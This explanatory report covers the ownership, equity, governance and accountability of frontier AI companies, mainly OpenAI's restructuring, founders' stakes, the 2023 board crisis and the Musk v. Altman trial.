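# Who builds and directs frontier AI, and what they gain from it

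## Ownership, control and accountability: the terms needed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of making them. A small number of companies do this work. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, and several more operate in China. In and around these companies, a few hundred founders, executives, investors and senior researchers decide to build the models, how fast to do it, and what precautions to take. Many have become very rich from it. This report covers who these people are, what they gain, and who has the authority to stop them.

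Who owns and controls frontier AI matters to everyone else because, by its builders' own account, the technology could bring great benefits and serious harm. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He also listed loss of control over AI systems, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among the risks, and acknowledged that commercial incentives can make them worse. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects that AI could eventually help cure all diseases.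 He also called a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade unacceptable, in an interview reported in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*.

People who sell a product have some reason to describe it as enormously powerful, so these forecasts are not neutral. They still show that the people in charge believe, or at least tell the public, that their choices will affect everyone. Amodei argues in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. If he is right, it matters a good deal who builds AI and what they stand to gain.

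### Four groups and what each decides

Founders and executives choose which models to train, when to release them and how much to spend on safety. For example, *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back a new model in September 2026 after it did poorly in safety evaluations. Altman said in an interview cited by Mint that he would, if necessary, make a decision "extremely against" investors' financial interest for the good of humanity. A chief executive's ability to carry out such a decision depends on who can dismiss them.

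That power usually lies with the board of directors, which shareholders usually elect. A controlling shareholder is a person or group with enough votes to decide most shareholder questions, whatever share of the company's value they own. Such a shareholder may never express a view about a particular model, but has the power to choose the people who do. The founder, chief executive and controlling shareholder are often the same person.

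Investors and suppliers decide whether frontier AI development can continue at its present scale. Investors provide money and set a price on the company when they invest, while suppliers provide chips and data centres. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that without adequate computing power it might be unable to train competitive models. SpaceX is also a rival developer and, as Boston 25 News noted, one of the few large customers on whom Anthropic depends for revenue. Being supplier, rival and customer at once gives SpaceX considerable influence over Anthropic that does not depend on owning shares.

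Researchers choose methods, run experiments and are often the first to see that something has gone wrong. They seldom have a formal vote on whether a model ships, but they have influence because they can leave, and a company cannot quickly replace the people who know how to train its models.

### Equity, and the gap between paper and money

Equity is part-ownership of a company, held as shares, or an option or unit whose value follows the share price. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price set in advance. The holder of an option to buy at $20 gains $140 if the share price reaches $160, and nothing if it never rises above $20. Companies usually give staff their equity in instalments over several years, and an employee who leaves early forfeits the remaining instalments.

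Dilution is the shrinking of a holder's fraction of a company when the company issues new shares. In an invented example, a company has 100 million shares worth $100 each, and a founder holds 2 million of them, a 2% stake worth $200 million. To buy chips, the company raises $4 billion by selling investors 25 million new shares at $160 each. The founder's 2 million shares are now 1.6% of the 125 million total. In general, a holder of a fraction *s* of a company with *N* shares owns *s* × *N*/(*N* + *n*) after the company issues *n* more to others. The founder owns a smaller fraction of the company without having sold any shares, but the stake is now worth $320 million because the share price rose from $100 to $160.

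Newspapers would call this a $20 billion company. That figure, the valuation, is the price of a new share multiplied by the total number of shares. But the new investors paid $4 billion, and nobody has tested whether the other 100 million shares would sell at $160. Investors in private rounds also often receive preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back first if the company does badly, so the price they pay can overstate what an ordinary share is worth.

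Now suppose the founder sells a quarter of the stake, 500,000 shares, at $160. The sale brings in $80 million before tax, which is realised wealth. The remaining 1.5 million shares, 1.2% of the company, are worth $240 million on paper. If the price later drops to $40, the paper wealth shrinks to $60 million, but the $80 million from the sale is unaffected. Owners of a private company can usually sell only when the company permits it, and after a stock market listing insiders commonly have to wait some months before selling. Paper wealth is still useful before it is realised, because banks lend against shares and shares carry votes.

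Valuations can change greatly in a short time. The L.A. Times reported that in September 2026 Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion for the listing it was preparing, up from $965 billion in its last private round. At that price, every existing holding would have roughly doubled on paper without any owner receiving cash. Rising share prices can also lead to reported losses. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, although its cash flow was positive over the same period. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, attributes most of the loss to notes that convert into shares, because the amount the company owed the noteholders rose with the value of the shares.

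### Votes without value

A share normally carries both economic rights, which are a claim on the company's value, and voting rights, which are a say in its decisions. A company can separate them by issuing several classes of shares.

In the most common arrangement, founders hold shares with ten votes each and everyone else holds shares with one. Suppose a founder has 100 million ten-vote shares and outside investors have 900 million one-vote shares. The founder owns 10% of the value but has 1,000 million of the 1,900 million votes, about 53%. A founder needs just over one eleventh of the shares, roughly 9.1%, for a majority of the votes. Dilution also matters much less to a founder who can raise billions by selling one-vote shares and stay in charge.

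A company can create a special class of shares that exists mainly to elect directors and has almost no economic value. It can give these shares to founders, or to trustees with no financial stake in the company. So a person's wealth is a poor guide to how much control they have.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Some frontier developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets the rules for those incorporated in Delaware, where large American firms usually incorporate.

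The company must name at least one specific public benefit in its founding certificate. At least every two years, it must also give its stockholders a statement that covers its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts on its performance and an assessment of its success. It doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require this.

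The duty to balance is weak. A director satisfies it by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in the company is not by itself a conflict of interest for this purpose. The public benefit provisions also give directors no duty to people who have an interest in the benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. A person harmed by an AI system may have other legal claims, but cannot sue on the ground that the directors struck the wrong balance.

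Only shareholders can do that, and only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. (Open Casebook points out that ordinary Delaware corporations set no minimum holding for shareholders who sue on the company's behalf.) In a private company worth $965 billion, 2% is about $19 billion of stock, which only a few founders and very large investors could put together. After a listing, $2 million of stock would be enough, so a moderately wealthy individual could qualify. The suit would still have to overcome the lenient standard for directors' decisions, so the form seems to protect directors who choose to give up profit more than it compels those who would rather not.

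### Limited liability and external effects

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they put into a company but do not have to pay its debts. If a company with $100 billion in assets causes $1 trillion of harm, its victims can recover at most $100 billion from it, plus whatever its insurers pay. Executives remain liable for their own fraud, even if they are also shareholders. Insurance may cover little of the remaining harm. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

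In a made-up case, a company worth $500 billion considers a release with a 90% chance of adding $200 billion to its value and a 10% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage, which would bankrupt it. Shareholders can lose only the $500 billion their shares are worth, so their expected result is 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 500, a gain of $130 billion. For everyone combined, leaving aside any benefit to users, the expected result is 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 5,000, a loss of $320 billion. Shareholders who cared only about money would vote for the release.

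Most of the damage in that example is an external effect, meaning a benefit or harm to people who took no part in the decision and who neither pay nor are paid for it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, illustrates the idea with a Volkswagen recall over faulty brakes. Bad brakes endanger the people in the car, who are customers and may take their business elsewhere, but also pedestrians, who have no business to withdraw. Companies therefore tend to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders, unless liability law or regulation makes them bear the cost. Likewise, a company that cannot charge for the good it does to outsiders will tend to do too little of it.

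Askell and colleagues model companies as caring only about profit, but they use this assumption as a worst case. They find it implausible because people run companies, and many of those people care what their products do. They also worry that describing companies this way could help make it true.

Better engineering alone does not remove an AI system's external effects. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes a system that serves its operator's goals from one that serves society's. In one of its examples, a developer builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and changes nothing. Because the system already does exactly what its operator wants, only someone with power over the operator can change the outcome.

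### Accountability

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need not be formal punishments, and the forum need not ever impose them, but they must be possible. This definition is narrower than the common use of the word for almost any kind of good conduct, and an observer can check whether it is met. *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024) applies it to AI developers and stresses that consequences can also be rewards.

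Transparency, consultation and control are often mistaken for accountability under this definition. Transparency is not enough, because publishing information does not oblige anyone in particular to examine it. Consultation takes place before a decision is made, too early for anyone to give an account of it. Control is broader than accountability, since a supplier who cuts off a developer's computing power controls the developer without hearing any explanation.

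Bovens wrote about European Union institutions, but his test applies fairly well to companies. A prospectus passes because the law obliges the company to publish one, the securities regulator can question it, and investors can refuse to buy or can sue if it misleads them. But this forum consists of people concerned with the investment, and it excludes the pedestrians in the Volkswagen example. An essay by a chief executive is a harder case. Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny", and that AI labs should not be the only ones to make the key decisions about AI. When Amodei called for slower development, Karpf asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the industry should police itself at all, but Amodei had no formal duty to answer. Bovens counts journalists as possible forums and bad publicity as a possible consequence, so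 public criticism can provide some accountability under his definition, though it is weak and unreliable.

Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the same access to AI systems that employees have, and that Altman agreed to adopt the idea. These evaluators would closely resemble the ombudsman Bovens discusses, who can investigate and recommend but usually has to rely on parliament to act. Evaluators who find a dangerous model also need a body that can act on their findings.

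Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a large organisation's conduct that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. A forum can hold the whole company responsible, or the person at the top, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Medical tribunals take the individual approach and examine a single doctor's conduct. AI research has no licensing body that could do the same.

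### Three questions for every case

These terms let us compare people as different as a founder with a majority of the votes and an engineer with a few thousand stock options. For each person, we can ask what they own, what they control and to whom they are accountable.

Some of the people who build and direct frontier AI founded their company, some bought their way in, and others were hired. Each route involves selection, meaning any process by which the people who end up in a role differ systematically from those who do not. People may be selected partly for their willingness to build something they believe to be dangerous.

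A private return is whatever a person or firm gains from building AI, including power, status and satisfaction in the work as well as money. Altman, for example, told an interviewer that it would be the most important work he ever touched, which is a non-financial return. For financial returns, it matters whether a gain is realised or only on paper, and when it was calculated.

To establish who can restrain or remove the people in control, one has to identify the forum they answer to, what information it can demand, what it can do with that information, and whether the person it is supposed to judge also controls its votes.

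## OpenAI: from charity to a company worth hundreds of billions

OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory without shareholders. Its founders wanted AI to benefit humanity as a whole and hoped to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). In March 2026 investors bought shares in the company at a valuation of $852 billion. A charity still appoints the company's directors, and one founder, who invested no money, owns almost $30 billion of the company's stock.

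### The founders, the donors and the fight over control

*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the announcement, which was signed by Greg Brockman, an engineer, and Ilya Sutskever, a prominent AI researcher. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and other backers pledged $1 billion, though they expected OpenAI to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. Musk wanted a counterweight to Google. Brockman testified that at a dinner that led to OpenAI's founding, Musk asked whether Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, was evil, according to a summary of the testimony in The Indian Express (*$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*).

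The donors gave much less than the headline figure. Musk testified that he gave $38 million between 2016 and 2020. Brockman promised $100,000 in a 2015 email meant to attract other donors but never paid it, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026).

The charitable purpose helped with recruitment. Sutskever confirmed in testimony that he turned down a $6 million salary at Google to join (Observer, *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*, 2026), and Musk has called hiring him the "linchpin" of OpenAI's success. A laboratory that pays less than Google and promises to work for everyone will tend to attract people who care about the purpose. It will also attract people who think the technology is close and want to be the ones who build it, and outsiders can't easily tell the two groups apart until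 there is money to divide.

In 2017 the founders fell out over who would control OpenAI if it became a business. Musk has since described himself as the donor who insisted on a charity, but OpenAI's lawyer confronted him in court with emails from the time in which he backed a for-profit structure and a takeover by Tesla, his car company, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk was willing to accept a for-profit company as long as he controlled it. Musk testified that he knew about the early discussions and that Altman assured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, as CNA's *Former OpenAI executive Sutskever discloses nearly $7 billion stake in AI firm* reported. These accounts may describe different months. Musk left the board in 2018.

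In 2017 Altman also gave Brockman a stake, then worth $10 million, in his family office, the private firm that manages Altman's investments. Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, told Musk in an email that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam" because of it. When Musk's lawyers asked Brockman about his loyalty to Altman, he replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that." OpenAI had no shares to hand out at the time, so Altman's gift may have partly served the purpose that equity serves in an ordinary start-up.

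### Returns with a ceiling

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's board. The subsidiary could take money from investors and give staff a financial stake, and Microsoft began investing that year.

Investors received a right to a share of future profits, capped at 100 times the value of their original holding. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explained. Someone who put in $10 million could collect at most $1 billion. The cap would matter only if OpenAI made extraordinary profits, which it might well do if it achieved its goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

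The nonprofit shrank after OpenAI created the subsidiary. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to the tax filings cited in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI first proposed a recapitalisation, which replaces one set of claims on a company with another, that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then, OpenAI had dropped the plan and agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge.

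The deal closed on 28 October 2025. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). OpenAI's *Our structure* gave the split among the other holders. The dollar figures below are based on a total value of about $500 billion.

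| Holder, October 2025 | Share of OpenAI Group | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former staff, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

These percentages have probably fallen since. Jacobs reported in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at the $852 billion valuation. If that valuation includes the new money and neither the Foundation nor Microsoft bought new shares, the Foundation's stake shrank to about 22% and Microsoft's to about 23%, though both stakes would still have gained value on paper.

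Microsoft profits from OpenAI as a supplier as well as a shareholder. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud computing services, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but it keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. Jacobs reported that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 went to Microsoft.

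The recapitalisation also abolished the profit caps. Whether this hurt the nonprofit depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. In a simplified, invented example, outside investors hold claims capped at $1 trillion in total. Under the old rules, the nonprofit receives nothing until the company has paid out $1 trillion, and then receives everything. With ordinary shares, it receives 26 cents of every dollar from the start. The nonprofit therefore gets $208 billion instead of nothing if the company pays out $800 billion over its lifetime, but $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion if the company pays out $10 trillion. It gets the same amount under either arrangement if total payouts are *C*/(1 − 0.26), where *C* is the total cap, or about $1.35 trillion in this example.

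So the nonprofit gained if OpenAI becomes a very successful ordinary company, but lost if AI makes its owners richer than any investors in history. A warrant would offset some of that loss by giving the nonprofit the right to more shares if the share price passes a set level. The number of shares depends on how far the price is above that level when the warrant expires after 15 years.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interest in a company worth well over $500 billion and came away with about a quarter. He conceded that OpenAI's earlier plan would have been far worse, and compared the outcome to talking a mugger down to half your money. Delaware's Attorney General did hire independent financial advisers to analyse the deal. Advisers could reasonably have found the exchange fair at 2025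 prices, though, and the nonprofit would still have given up most of its claim in the extreme case that the caps were there for.

### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had authority over the deal because OpenAI's parent was a charity. Delaware's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated in the state. In OpenAI's case, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's Attorney General supervises charities that hold assets in that state. Both agreed not to object in return for commitments.

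The safety commitments go further than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance interests. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

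The nonprofit's control depends on a special class of stock, Class N. Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed, the nonprofit's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors as long as the nonprofit holds this stock. The board can also remove directors, although the agreement does not describe that power as exclusive. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission or sell itself. The nonprofit's board may give up the Class N shares, but it must tell the Attorney General at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control or to any loss of its right to appoint directors.

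The California Attorney General qualifies as a forum under Bovens's test of accountability. Senior company managers must be available to meet the office every quarter. The company must publish a progress report every year, which Delaware law alone would not require. The office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major transactions, and the San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes. But the Attorney General also has to think about the state's economy. The agreement begins with several paragraphs about jobs, economic impact and tax revenue, and OpenAI's first numbered commitment is to keep its headquarters in California.

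Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Experts and advocates quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* thought the company could end up in charge in many ways. One problem is that the two boards overlap. When the deal closed, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board, according to Transformer, so the others were supervising themselves. The California agreement gave the nonprofit a year to have a second director who was not on the company's board. It also requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in keeping their duties apart, provided by the company's own compliance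 chief and outside lawyers.

Weissman overlooked one occasion when the nonprofit's board overruled the company's management. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and lost control within five days.

### A $167 billion charity

At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and about $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quoted these figures from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained. The Foundation had begun the year with about $14 million. During the year it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end assets. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) also reported the grants.

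The comparison is a little unfair, since the recapitalisation closed only two months before the end of the year and shares in a private company are hard to sell. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets a year. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so the rule does not apply to it. If it did, the foundation would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year.

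The OpenAI Foundation has promised money faster than it has paid it out. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", which includes model safety and defence against biological threats, but set no deadline. In March 2026 it said it would grant at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of it, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend.

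People from OpenAI fill several of the Foundation's senior posts. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the AI resilience programme and Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, runs the work with civil society. They may understand the risks better than most outsiders, but it is harder to imagine them funding serious criticism of OpenAI.

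The Foundation also has a conflict of interest that more independent staff would not remove, because almost all its wealth is OpenAI stock. If its safety committee stopped a release and OpenAI's share price fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on paper, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. The directors would not be losing their own money, so they are probably under less pressure than a shareholder would be. But they might sincerely believe that $14 billion of medical research is worth some risk.

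Brian Mittendorf, who studies nonprofit accounting at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity as its makers envisioned is as important as the grants.

### Brockman's and Sutskever's stakes

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's leaders came to trial in spring 2026, and the testimony revealed how much some of the founders had gained. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, disclosed a stake worth nearly $30 billion and said he had not invested his own money, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). The stake is about 3.5% of the company at the March valuation. He testified that he received it in 2018, when OpenAI's commercial success was uncertain, and that he took no part in the board vote on it.

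Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, read out a line from Brockman's 2017 journal: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman replied that money was secondary to his work, as the Daily Tribune's *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit* (2026) reported.

The journal shows that Brockman was thinking about becoming a billionaire while he worked for a charity. It doesn't show what he would have done if he had to choose between the money and the mission, and people write many things in journals that they never act on. His business dealings may be more informative. Brockman owned shares in the chip start-up Cerebras while OpenAI was planning to spend heavily on its chips, and he argued that OpenAI should buy or merge with the company. He said he had told colleagues about the investment, though not Musk directly, because "Elon is sometimes hard to get a hold of".

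Sutskever testified that his OpenAI stake was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion the previous November, about six months earlier. The increase came long after he had stopped having any say in what the company did. He had left in May 2024 and founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in April 2025.

### A chief executive without shares

Altman received no shares when OpenAI began to give them out. A Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in April 2026 put his 2024 salary at $66,000, while NDTV Profit put his salary at around $76,000 a year. He has what he calls a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" to OpenAI through an old Y Combinator investment. "I'm doing this because I love it," he told a Senate hearing in 2023.

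This frees Altman from one conflict of interest. A chief executive with $30 billion of shares would have a large personal reason to release a profitable model that might be dangerous. But Altman has a large fortune, most of it in other companies. The Journal described a portfolio of hundreds of start-ups, several of which have struck lucrative deals with OpenAI. He has pledged his start-up shares as collateral for a line of credit at JPMorgan, which he uses to make further investments.

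The clearest example is Helion, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman has been a shareholder since 2014, and put in $375 million in 2021. When Helion began to run short of cash, he proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million at a valuation of about $35 billion. Helion's previous funding round, in January 2025, had valued it at $5.4 billion. Some OpenAI employees doubted that the technology would work. Some also stayed out of an internal chat channel about the proposal because they worried their messages might end up in court.

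OpenAI refused to invest in Helion but agreed to a contract that lets it buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Helion cited the contract to other investors while seeking money at a valuation of $15 billion. At that price Altman's existing shares would be worth nearly three times as much as in January 2025. He had recused himself from OpenAI's decisions about Helion, and in March 2026 he left Helion's board.

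In summer 2025, Altman proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket company in which his family office holds shares. People close to OpenAI said in December that those talks were no longer active, but discussions about a launch agreement continued into 2026.

Owning OpenAI shares would have reduced this kind of conflict for Altman, but not removed it. For example, if a chief executive owns 20% of a supplier and his company overpays that supplier by $100 million, he gains $20 million. If he also owns 3% of his own company, he loses $3 million on those shares, which still leaves him $17 million ahead. Boards of listed companies usually deal with this problem by barring top executives from holding large outside stakes. They also pay these executives in company stock, which brings back the incentive to put the share price ahead of safety.

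This evidence suggests that Altman has fewer conflicts of interest than his co-founders over OpenAI's share price, but more over which companies OpenAI does business with. Conflicts over business partners are also harder for outsiders to see, because private start-ups publish little about their owners. After Altman was reinstated in 2023, the new board set up a committee to review conflicts and strengthened its policy, but never disclosed the details. The refusal to invest in Helion suggests that someone inside OpenAI was able to say no to him.

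Altman now regrets having taken no equity. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) describes a Vanity Fair interview in which he said that having none turned out to be a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people do not think about the world that way. At the New York Times DealBook Summit, he said he should have listened to Brockman, who had urged him to take shares. When Vanity Fair asked whether he does the job for power, he said this "would be closer to true" and talked about having the most interesting and impactful job in the world.

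### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The board could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. Its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, as Time noted, and the investors had no vote. Altman had helped design this structure.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. In a public statement quoted in *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), they alleged that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned the same day.

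The directors had more specific concerns than they made public. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year and had compiled evidence of what he considered dishonesty. He later testified that Altman undermined executives and pitted them against one another. Some directors felt they knew too little about Altman's investments to judge how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth.

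Over the weekend Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. At some point during the five days the board also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which Sutskever was "not excited" about. Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed, and that night the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, to replace Murati.

Early on Monday, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. OpenAI's staff then sent the board a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who did so three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

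Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, D'Angelo kept his, and Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined. Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their seats back.

### Why the staff sided with Altman

Many employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of staff shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. Employees who had expected to sell within weeks stood to lose a lot of money.

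This can't be the whole explanation, because more than 90% of the staff signed, probably including many who had joined too recently to have much to sell. The letter is also weaker evidence of motives than it looks, because signing carried very little risk. Employees' shares would keep their value if the board gave in, and they could take jobs at Microsoft if it didn't. Signing did not oblige anyone to leave, and once most of the staff had signed, anyone who refused would have stood out.

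Loyalty to Altman surely moved some people to sign. But Murati signed too, and her testimony suggests that a person could want Altman back without trusting him. Sutskever still held his view of Altman's conduct when he reversed course. He testified that he did so because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed, and he called the reversal a "Hail Mary". It also protected shares now worth $7 billion, but his original vote had put those shares at risk, so money alone did not decide what he did.

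The board explained almost nothing about the dismissal, which made the staff's choice easy. Nadella, whose company was OpenAI's largest investor, testified that he never got a clear reason for it and described the episode as "amateur city". Sutskever conceded that the process "seemed rushed". The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its powers. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that the directors had fired him without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

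Most plausibly, the staff's equity gave them a strong reason to resist, and the board gave them no reason to accept the loss. Nobody can say how much each factor contributed. If the directors had published what Murati later said under oath, some employees might have hesitated, although by Monday it would probably have been too late.

The board clearly had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not make employees stay, and a wealthy partner had offered to hire everyone who left. The 2025 agreements with the attorneys general confirm the nonprofit's legal powers but do not change the staff's ability to leave.

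### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, after founding his own AI company. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves and had broken a charitable trust, a duty to use donations for the purpose the donor intended. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to remove both men and return the company to nonprofit form. Reports of the sum he demanded range from $134 billion to $180 billion.

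The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. Musk's lawyers used Brockman's journal, his $30 billion stake, and testimony from former colleagues who considered Altman dishonest. Asked whether he was an honest person, Altman answered "I believe so", then changed his answer to "yes", Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reported. OpenAI's lawyers responded with Musk's emails from 2017 and argued that his donations had no conditions and that he had acted only after ChatGPT succeeded.

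On 18 May, after about two hours, the jury found against Musk, deciding only that he had sued too late. Jurors did not have to consider whether OpenAI had done anything wrong on any claim they found to be outside the statute of limitations. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and said substantial evidence supported it. No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed the charity. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

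His description of the verdict is fair but incomplete, because a deadline exists partly to stop people from waiting to see whether a venture becomes valuable before they object to it. Musk was also an awkward representative for the charity's beneficiaries, since he ran a competitor and had once wanted to take over OpenAI himself.

Musk needs a separate final judgment on the claims he lost before he can appeal them in the usual way, because other claims in the case remain open. He asked the judge for one on 19 May. As of August, the judge had not granted it and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*.

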